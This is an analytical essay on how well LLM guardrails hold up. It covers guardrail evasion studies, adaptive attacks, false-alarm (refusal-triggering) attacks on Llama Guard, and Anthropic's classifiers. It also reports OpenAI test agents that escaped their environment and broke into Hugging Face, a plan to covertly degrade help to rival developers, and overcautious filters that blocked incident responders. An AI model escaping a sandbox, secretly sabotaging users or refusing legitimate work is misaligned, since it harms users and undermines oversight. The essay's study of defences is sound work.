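Four of the five researchers work at both Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems and so benefits from high evasion rates. Mindgard's public notice of the weakness, *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024), ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. However, outsiders can repeat most of the work, because five of the six detectors are free to download and the attack prompts came from public collections.

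Mindgard told Microsoft on 6 June 2024 and published 18 days later. Disclosures to all the vendors ran from February 2024 to April 2025, and every vendor agreed to publication. Hackett and colleagues thank the vendors for a smooth process but report no fix. In 2025 Microsoft announced Spotlighting, an addition to Prompt Shield that helps it distinguish trusted from untrusted text in documents and emails. Spotlighting may be unrelated to Mindgard's findings, and no retest shows whether it changes Azure's rates in the table.

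### Ten guardrails on prompts they had not seen

An altered prompt is still a version of a known attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared known prompts with newly written ones. He tested ten downloadable guardrail models, from developers including Alibaba, Google, IBM, Meta and Nvidia, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts, mostly harmful requests in a business or research setting. He left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing, which helps explain why independent results for those products are so scarce.

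The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, gave the right verdict on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The second figure is based on only 145 prompts, so it has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is far too small to explain the gap.

Young suspects test-set contamination, meaning that the model was trained on the test prompts or close copies of them. The model can then recognise those prompts without having learned anything that helps it with others. Guardrail developers need examples of attacks, and public jailbreak collections are the obvious source. One of Young's public sources was JailbreakBench, which also supplied the 123 attacks in Unit 42's test of three cloud platforms. If those platforms' developers had trained their filters on it, the filters would do worse on unfamiliar attacks than Unit 42's figures suggest.

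Young admits he cannot prove contamination. His new prompts differ from the public ones in both style and age, and he chose styles he expected to work. A better test would use new prompts written in the style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard failed on those too, contamination would be the likely cause, but if it caught them, the drop would come mainly from the disguises.

Some of the new prompts may also be impossible to classify from their text. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a database. Whether that is an attack depends on whether the claim is true. Bhattarai and Vu likewise point out that a model cannot determine permissions from a request.

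The size of the drop also depends on Young's use of accuracy, which counts harmless prompts that a guardrail correctly allowed. Harmless prompts made up about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts but only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a lenient guardrail scores much better on the public set. The accuracy of Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. Young's totals imply that it caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so its accuracy fell almost entirely because the mix of prompts changed. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard still shows a large drop, from about 90% of harmful prompts caught to between 29% and 36%.

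So Young's claim that all the models got substantially worse on new attacks is too strong, but the model with the best public score did get much worse. A buyer who chose it for that score would have greatly overestimated how well it handles new attacks.

Two of the models also answered some prompts instead of classifying them, a failure that a miss rate doesn't capture. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses, and one of IBM's Granite Guardian models did it in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the guardrail was supposed to stop. Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational responses and checked only a sample by hand. How much damage they would do depends on how the surrounding program handles a guardrail response that isn't a verdict.

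### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Young wrote his prompts once and sent each of them once, whereas an adaptive attacker designs an attack for a particular defence and revises it according to how the defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that only testing against such attacks can support a claim that a defence is robust. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences they tested, although the majority of the 12 were originally published with attack success rates near zero.

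Part of their case against fixed tests resembles Young's. The public sets are small, and developers build defences with the same examples in mind. But fixed tests would be a problem even without this contamination. Someone who trains a classifier to recognise birds can reasonably hope that next year's birds will look like this year's, whereas an attacker looks for inputs unlike the ones in the test, because unfamiliar inputs are the ones that work. A fixed test therefore measures how a defence handles people who copy old attacks, and a low miss rate on it is little evidence that the defence will stop anyone else.

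An adaptive test can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure, because a better attacker might still succeed. Nasr and colleagues, who acknowledge this limit, gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence score. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how hard that was. An operator worried about casual attackers would read the same result very differently from one worried about an intelligence service.

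The detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested often missed attacks that looked like ordinary office notes. A lower threshold would have caught more of these attacks but also blocked many real office notes. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors useful because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. One of the 12 defences they broke, Spotlighting, shares its name with Microsoft's addition to Prompt Shield, though the product may differ from the version they tested.

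*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that if adaptive attackers can get past any detector by searching, improving its score on a fixed test may not slow them down much. It holds that a detector that is 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically not measurably harder to evade. It recommends signals that an attacker cannot easily change, such as where a text came from. For example, the mail server's record of who sent an email is much harder to fake than the email's wording, which the sender controls completely.

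*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for defences that do not rely on a model's reading of text. It tested nine defensive set-ups against an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from models. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check on the model's answers in ordinary application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code can search for a secret reliably when the operator knows exactly what the secret is, but nobody can list all harmful answers, so the result does not carry over to content filters in general.

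### Retraining on the attacks that worked

The obvious defence against an adaptive attack is to retrain the guardrail on it. Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* (March 2026) examines model judges, which are language models that give a one-word verdict on a text. It reports that Unit 42's tool reversed the judges' verdicts 99% of the time, and claims that retraining can bring this rate "near zero".

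It is unclear whether "near zero" covers attacks the judge has never seen. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, the research paper on the tool, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested judges that mark maths answers, and they say explicitly that they did not try to get past safety filters. Their attacks succeeded much less often in the setting they consider more realistic. They retrained three judges on some of the attack strings they had found and held back others, which came from different families of models.

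With strings of the kind used in training, the retrained judges wrongly accepted fewer than 4% of bad answers. With strings held back from training, two of the judges stayed below 1%, so retraining carried over to new attacks. The third, Omni-Judge, was still wrong 10% of the time, and about 12% of the time with a later batch of 3,954 new strings. Retraining Omni-Judge on a simpler selection of examples did not help, as its error rate on the held-back strings was 30% before and 32% after.

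Li, Wu and Liu also reran their search on two of the retrained judges and found nothing that worked. This is encouraging, but another attacker might search differently. They did not test repeated rounds of attack and retraining, which a company with a popular product faces. The results support Unit 42's claim for familiar attacks on these judges. For new attacks, the results depend heavily on the judge and the choice of training examples. All three authors worked at Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, when they began the research, and Unit 42's article advertises the company's security products.

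The two versions of Protect AI's detector show a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. The second version, released five months after the first, missed 20% of injections with changed characters, down from 77%. It still missed 68% of injections with changed words.

### Vassilev's proof

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no round of retraining can be the last, because any finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it. His proof adapts a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof in his December 2025 manuscript runs roughly as follows.

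1. There are infinitely many harmful prompts, since anyone can make a harmful prompt longer by adding harmless words to it.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many harmful prompts *x*, it is true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose that a checker could verify this statement for some *x*. Then someone could write a program that goes through all harmful prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
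4. That program consists of a fixed part, *c* bits long, plus about log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*. If *c* is 1,000 and *n* is 2,000, it is about 1,011 bits long. But it outputs *x*, and the checker has just verified that no program so short can do so.

This is a contradiction, so for large *n* there are true statements about harmful prompts that the checker can never verify. Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy.

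The conclusion goes further than the steps before it. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about how short a program for *x* can be, but a guardrail only has to decide whether to block *x*, which it might do without knowing anything about programs. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt is a finite rule that no prompt evades. The argument therefore needs at least the further assumption that the system must answer harmless requests, and a step that connects unverifiable statements with missed attacks. The manuscript does not spell out that step.

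Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. A guardrail has finitely many rules, but human language has endless ways to express the same intention, many of them ambiguous. The experiments with altered and adaptive attacks are consistent with this. He also addresses the objection that real models limit prompt length, which makes the number of possible prompts finite. His second theorem covers this case, and he adds that there are still too many possible prompts for any organisation to test them all.

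Vassilev's proof doesn't cover hard authorisation, even though he uses the word "guardrail" broadly enough to include access control and policy engines. He analyses attacks that arrive as prompts for a checker to classify, and a permission check like the one on the clerk's mail server doesn't classify prompts.

### How much an attack costs

Even if the theorem proves everything Vassilev wants it to, it proves only that a successful prompt exists. As he points out, it gives no method for finding one. It also doesn't establish how many there are or how hard they are to find, so it applies equally to a filter that misses one attack in a billion and one that misses half.

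What matters to an operator is how much an attacker must spend to beat the filter. If attempts are independent, and each costs *c* dollars and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average and spends *c*/*p* dollars. At one cent per attempt, a filter that lets through one attempt in 1,000 costs $10 to beat on average, and one that lets through one in a million costs $10,000. These figures are probably too high for adaptive attackers.

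Following the same reasoning, Vassilev recommends in NIST's June 2026 announcement that companies have red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, continually search for new prompts before real attackers find them. He advises companies to update their guardrails against whatever the red teams find, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack still succeeds. The goal is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

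This is sensible advice, though Vassilev offers no measurements to show that updating can raise the cost that far. Attackers can share what they find, and he notes that a weakness discovered in one company's system soon leads to attacks on others that have it. The first attacker may therefore pay $10,000 to find a weakness that the next hundred use for free. Updates counter this by making old discoveries useless, but each one may also block some harmless prompts that resemble the new attack. An operator who adds rules for years without measuring false alarms will end up with a filter that users hate.

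Companies could automate part of the work. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password management company 1Password, wants every change to a model or its instructions to trigger a predefined suite of attacks. The suite will catch an update that reopens an old weakness, but because its attacks are fixed, the company still has to pay someone to look for new ones.

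## Anthropic's classifiers and the blocked Hugging Face investigation

A content filter is most justified when the answer itself is harmful. If someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the reply is all he needs, so restricting access to a mailbox or checking a recipient's address would not help. A permission check could bar him from the model, but once he has access, something has to judge the text. A filter can be worth having here even if, as Vassilev argues, every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it.

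Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published two papers on filters of this kind, which it calls constitutional classifiers. The classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From written rules to a trained filter

The "constitution" is a list of plain-English rules naming the kinds of content the filter should allow and the kinds it should block. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The list of allowed topics is essential because the classifier learns from it that most chemistry questions are harmless.

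Training then goes roughly as follows.

1. A language model without safety training writes questions on every topic in the constitution, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and dressing them up as known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A language model invents further attacks, and contractors supply a large stock of harmless text.
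4. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the result, one for users' prompts and one for the model's answers.

If a new danger turns up, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate fresh examples, without waiting to collect real attacks.

After each token (a word or part of one) that the model writes, the output classifier estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as one estimate passes the threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it is written, but one estimate that is too high is enough to stop a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues allow for this by gradually training the classifier on the highest estimate so far, which determines whether the answer is cut off.

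### The version that attackers tested and the version that users could stand

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Each was given the same ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

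None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's to count as a success. Nine contained answers to more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, so the attackers did extract something, but many of the best reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention the right things.

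However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, for chemical weapons only, and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry.

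No single version in the paper achieved both results. The version that withstood the bounty was unusable, and the one that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points covered a narrower subject and was not tested in the bounty. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved training to the full set of weapons rules from the bounty, the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.7%.

The focus on universal jailbreaks makes sense because making a weapon takes many steps. Repeated attempts favour an attacker who needs only one to succeed, but a novice building a weapon needs every step to succeed. A novice with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, in which failed steps still yield partial information, and call it illustrative. The model assumes that the steps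 are independent, but a universal jailbreak would make them dependent, because a method that worked on the first step would work on the rest. The model also ignores retries.

### Reading the answer next to the question

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that further testing had found ways past the old design. A classifier that sees only the question or only the answer can miss harm that is obvious from the two together. The attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

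The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the question. It needed 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

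In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which takes almost no extra compute. It takes numbers the model has already computed while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. A higher sum means the exchange looks more like a harmful one. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to the second classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. Averaging helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

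The table gives the results for each design. In it, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
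| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the final design were as easy to break as the old one, testers would have expected between three and four flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer designs had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one, which is better evidence that reading the question and answer together helps. But the target questions and the bounty's payment rules changed during the testing.

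Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty for the design that runs a low-compute classifier first also produced none, but experts outside the programme later broke that design with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, report this in a footnote and give no comparable result from outside experts for the final design. A similar effort would probably find a universal jailbreak for the final design too.

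The newer paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But its table lists the old design at 0.073%, so most of that improvement did not come from the new architecture.

### When a thousand wrongful blocks are worth it

Real attempts to get help with a weapon are presumably rare, so even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, most refused requests are probably harmless.

That can still be a good bargain. Let *q* be the chance that a given request is harmful, *H* the damage done by answering a harmful request and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing is the better choice when *qH* is larger than (1 − *q*)*C*, that is, when

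*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If helping a weapon maker is a million times worse than annoying a chemistry student, the filter should refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The filter is then worth using even though almost all its refusals are wrong, which is true of few other filters. For an insult or a mildly dangerous recipe, the harm of helping (*H*) is perhaps a few times the harm of wrongly refusing (*C*), so a filter whose refusals are usually wrong does more harm than good.

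The rule assumes that refusing prevents the harm. If the user can get the same answer from a textbook or another model, *H* shrinks to the harm from whatever extra help this model would have given. *C* also varies widely between users, since a student who gets no answer loses a few minutes and a hospital toxicologist may lose much more.

### Fable 5 and the word "hello"

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict filters that covered much broader subjects than before. Its classifiers detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Fable either gives no answer or passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. According to Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic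 thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most questions connected with biology work.

Users complained within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several of their complaints in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* for The Register, a technology news site. An immunologist found that the word "cancer" set off the biology filter. Another user could not get help editing the résumé of a security architect. Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a division of the Gates Foundation, reported that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Because this happened in nearly all his sessions, the classifier may have been reacting to something about his account or set-up rather than the greeting. Silicon Canals also reported that Fable could not explain what a prion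 (a disease-causing protein) is without switching models. It quoted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

These are anecdotes, and people whose questions went through had no reason to post about it. Anthropic said the classifiers fire in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, including any real attacks. The 0.05% in the 2026 paper is hard to compare with this because it counts single requests and covers weapons only. If each session had ten requests and the classifiers fired on one request in each affected session, 5% of sessions would be about 0.5% of requests, ten times the paper's rate. Anthropic soon acknowledged to The Register that it had made the safeguards too strict.

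A false alarm does less harm if the request is handed to Opus 4.8 than if it is refused outright, since most people still get a decent answer. This doesn't help someone who needs Fable specifically. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, it handed over every task.

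Anthropic planned to limit Fable's help with a fourth kind of request without telling the user. If Fable detected that someone was developing a rival advanced model, it would give worse help. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and that within days it withdrew the plan and made these interventions visible. Hidden limits let mistaken interventions persist, because users can't complain about interventions they never learn of.

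Anthropic made its cybersecurity filter even stricter later that month. The US government had used export controls to stop distribution of Fable 5 after reports of a jailbreak that got past its guardrails on cyber tasks (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). When Anthropic re-released the model on 30 June, a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by The Stack that it had "deliberately set the safety classifiers to trigger" on requests it knew were probably harmless.

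### The responders' 17,000 events

Nine days later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could hack without the classifiers it uses in public products. The agents had escaped the test environment to look for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers.

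Hugging Face did not know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, and its responders wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet. Their requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and the providers' guardrails blocked them. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected.

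The disclosure did not name a provider or country, but press accounts soon added details. The Stack referred to unnamed US models, Forlini to a model from one of the leading US companies, and the programmer Willison said he was guessing that it meant Anthropic and OpenAI. Some coverage also gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* says Hugging Face used it to "rein in" the attacker, whereas the disclosure describes using it only for the forensic analysis.

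In a longer technical report on 27 July, Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The hosted models therefore presumably did some of it. The first disclosure used the plural "providers", but the coverage of the report names only Anthropic and does not establish that OpenAI's models blocked anything. According to a passage reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the final count was about 17,600 actions, and GLM-5.2 helped decipher most of the agents' encrypted payloads.

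It is less clear whether classifiers or the models themselves blocked the requests. July's first account says that guardrails blocked them, which suggests classifiers outside the model. The second says that the models refused, which suggests refusal training. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says that the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one, which is consistent with either. Both may have been involved, since Fable's classifier could have stopped a request and handed it to Opus 4.8, which could then have refused it. The difference matters for the remedy, because a provider can loosen a classifier for one customer much more easily than it can retrain a model.

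Hugging Face also did not say how many requests failed or how much time the team lost. The damage may have been modest because the team had a working substitute. A company without the staff or machines to run a large model would have been worse off.

### The same commands from an attacker and a responder

A better classifier might not have helped much, because the responders were submitting the attackers' own commands and the text itself was hostile. The responders could have explained who they were, but attackers say the same thing. CNA notes that in recent breaches attackers had tricked models by presenting the work as legitimate defence. A guardrail that accepted the responders' explanation would also have to accept the attackers', unless it could verify who was making the request.

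The case for strictly filtering weapons instructions does not carry over to exploits. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for detailed instructions for a nerve agent, so strict filtering seriously wrongs few people. But many people need to analyse exploits, most urgently during an attack, so *C* in the rule above is large. *H* is smaller than it looks, because the exploits in the log already existed and their makers had used them. However, a provider who sees only the request cannot tell that these exploits are evidence.

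Nobody planned the loss of service. Some malware contains text meant to provoke refusals, but OpenAI's agents were looking for test solutions, and their commands triggered the guardrails because they were real attack commands. For the responders, the effect was much the same as a denial of service. Only the responders were affected, since the attacking agents were running with reduced refusals and no production classifiers.

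David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have their tools refuse to examine attack code during an incident. Hugging Face's business is built on open models, so he benefits if people believe this, though that doesn't make him wrong. In its disclosure, Hugging Face was more careful than either man, writing that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

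### Letting permission choose the filter

The providers have responded by loosening the filters for customers they have vetted. OpenAI let Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber programme and encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic already had Project Glasswing, for people who defend computer systems and critical infrastructure, and was setting up a programme for selected biology researchers. Members can use Claude Mythos 5, which, as Claburn explains, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the same safeguards.

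Before the content filter screens a request, these programmes use ordinary code to check whether the account may use the less restricted model. If it may, a looser filter applies. If not, the strict one does. The permission check can be exact about the account, but it only selects the filter. Whether a particular request is legitimate remains a matter of judgement.

Vetting helps because a customer's identity is evidence that the text doesn't contain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 unvetted customers who send security questions is an attacker, compared with one in 100,000 vetted ones, and that an attacker is 50 times as likely as anyone else to send a certain piece of exploit code. The chance that a customer who sends that code is an attacker is then about 5% if he is unvetted and about 0.05% if he is vetted. A provider could sensibly refuse the unvetted customer and answer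 the vetted one, but a classifier that sees only the text could not tell them apart. The size of the difference depends on how good the vetting is.

OpenAI's announcement does not say what an applicant has to prove. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* compares controlling access to the "know your customer" checks banks use to establish who a client is. A provider can reasonably check a person's name, employer and line of work in advance, but not the purpose of future requests. A vetted employee who turns malicious therefore keeps the looser filter until someone notices.

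The intruder at Hugging Face collected cloud credentials. If an intruder steals a company's key to a less restricted model, it can use that model too. The provider would probably suspend the account, and the incident responders would then lose access to the model when they need it. Keeping separate emergency credentials away from the ordinary systems would reduce this risk.

Vetting also leaves people out. An honest independent researcher may have no employer to vouch for him, and an applicant whose servers are under attack can't wait until next week for approval. Hugging Face got into OpenAI's programme only after it was attacked. Joining one provider's programme doesn't loosen another's filters either. Hugging Face's report named Anthropic's models, but the company received access to OpenAI's. Delangue complained that all defenders need powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". Lambert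 sees no reason to deny access to academics and people at nonprofits, himself included. One of his readers, who researches language models for genomics, wrote that he would not even try to use Fable.

Providers could fix some of this by vetting likely victims in advance and approving emergency requests quickly. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, wants them to move from one refusal layer for everybody towards "controlled capability allocation". The programmes do roughly this on a small scale.

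Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident. Such a model can run without a provider's filter or approval. It also keeps the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, whereas trusted access to a hosted model sends them to the provider. But attackers can download the same model. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 is about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable's filter is triggered. If the two are also about equal at hacking, a strict cyber filter on Opus 4.8 mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules, and the filter on Fable protects only to the extent that Fable is better at hacking than the models anyone can download.

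## Forced false alarms in Llama Guard

An attacker might plan to get incident responders blocked, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) of the University of Michigan tested whether someone could deliberately make a guardrail block harmless requests. They first posted the study in October 2024 and published it at a workshop in October 2025. Their main target was Llama Guard, Meta's family of downloadable guardrail models. These models label a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, also label the kind of harm.

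This attack exploits a guardrail's false alarms, whereas a jailbreak exploits its misses. It is harder than a jailbreak in one way, because the attacker never sees the victim's request and the added text has to work on whatever the victim asks. But the attack succeeds as soon as the guardrail outputs "unsafe", so it is easier in that the added text doesn't also have to work on the model behind the guardrail.

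### What the attacker needs

Many programs that use a language model put the user's words into a prompt template, a stored text with standing instructions, before sending them off. The template is often in a settings file on the user's computer. In the first version of the attack, the attacker gets a short text into that template, and the guardrail on the server then reads it with every request. The attacker doesn't need to break into the server, but he does need a way to change the file or persuade the user to change it. To choose an effective text, he also needs the guardrail's weights, which anyone can download for Llama Guard, or at least the ability to send the guardrail requests and see its replies.

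In the second version, the attacker corrupts the safeguard through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The attacker needs access to the server or the training tools, or must get the victim to train on a doctored dataset, but does not need to tamper with the victim's computer. In a variant, the corrupted model refuses only requests that contain a particular innocent-looking sentence, so the attacker must also insert that sentence into the victim's template.

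### 40 characters at the end of a request

The harmless test requests included general questions, programming, maths, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. The table gives the share that each safeguard blocked, averaged over 20 runs, and the average length of the text when it came at the end.

| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Blocked, text at end | Blocked, text at random position | Length (characters) |
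|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Weights | 96.3% | 53.5% | 42 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Weights | 97.2% | 79.6% | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8% | 83.5% | 40 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Weights | 99.9% | 94.3% | 28 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 51.3% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 15.5% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.0% | 16 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date. Only the Llama Guard models are guardrails in the strict sense. Vicuna, an open chatbot model, and OpenAI's two GPT models refused because of their own training.

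Zhang and colleagues say that Llama Guard became more vulnerable with each version. The increase comes almost entirely from attack text placed somewhere other than the end, since text at the end already made the first version block 96% of requests. Restricting the text to English words hardly helped the defender, as 30 characters still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.4% of requests. Banning a list of toxic words as well only lengthened the text to 49 characters, so searching templates for offensive words would not reliably find it. The attack worked better on short requests than on long ones.

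GPT-4o resisted much better. The researchers attribute this to its reasoning, but they did not test that explanation, and GPT-4o does not write out an analysis before it answers. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes how an attacker can deny service by slowing down guardrails that do write out an analysis.

Texts made to trigger false alarms in Llama Guard 3 also worked on some other models. They caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of harmless requests, Vicuna 55% and the first Llama Guard 28%, but GPT-4o under 1%. An attacker who cannot get a guardrail's weights may therefore succeed by using the weights of a closely related model.

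The fine-tuning results cover only OpenAI's models. Fine-tuning on ten doctored examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refuse 2%. With 20 examples and a trigger sentence, the rates rose to 78% and 12.5%. The paper's introduction presents the 78% as universal refusal, but it applies only to requests that contain the trigger. No result shows how easily an attacker could corrupt Llama Guard this way.

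Zhang and colleagues also tried two existing defences against the template attack. One randomly alters each request before the guardrail reads it, and the other adds text meant to counteract the attacker's. With these defences in place, the attack still caused roughly 40% of harmless requests to be blocked, though the paper is ambiguous about whether that was the best or the worst result. Even without an attack, guardrails using these defences caught less than 30% of harmful content and wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests.

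### Why not just break the program?

Anyone who can edit a victim's template could also delete it or crash the program. Zhang and colleagues reply that their attack is stealthier than a shutdown. They have a point, because a crash is obviously a fault, while a block comes with a message about policy. The victim will probably rephrase the request or complain about an overcautious filter, and to the provider the filter appears to be working. The user whose Claude Fable 5 session switched models at "hello!" had no easy way to find out why.

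The provider's overall statistics might not reveal the attack either. Suppose a guardrail has a 1% false alarm rate, but 1% of harmless requests carry the attacker's text and the guardrail blocks 97% of those. The victims can barely use the service, but the overall false alarm rate rises only to about 2%. The provider would have to check the rate for each customer or template to see the attack clearly.

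But a user who has 97% of their requests blocked, including harmless questions about the weather, will suspect a fault within minutes and can locate it by trying the same question without the template. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have to block far fewer requests, which the study did not examine. The study measured stealth by how short the attack text was and how little it resembled known harmful prompts. These measures bear on whether a person reading the template would notice the text, but the study did not test this with people. Zhang and colleagues write that inspecting the user's files can remove the threat. A provider could automate much of this inspection by regularly sending a known harmless request through each template.

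An attacker who already controls the victim's computer therefore gains little from triggering the guardrail, except some delay before anyone finds the cause. This objection is much weaker when the attacker lacks that control. People copy prompt templates from online articles, so an attacker may only have to publish one. Some agents also add file contents to the model's input. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes provoking refusals by planting texts in a knowledge base that the model searches.

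### Harmless pictures marked as violent crime

The most thorough later test, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses an attack that needs no access to a template. It slightly alters photographs of everyday scenes to make guardrails that read images classify them as unsafe. The imagined attacker posts the pictures online and waits for people to use them in their own requests. He needs the guardrail's weights, but no contact with the victim.

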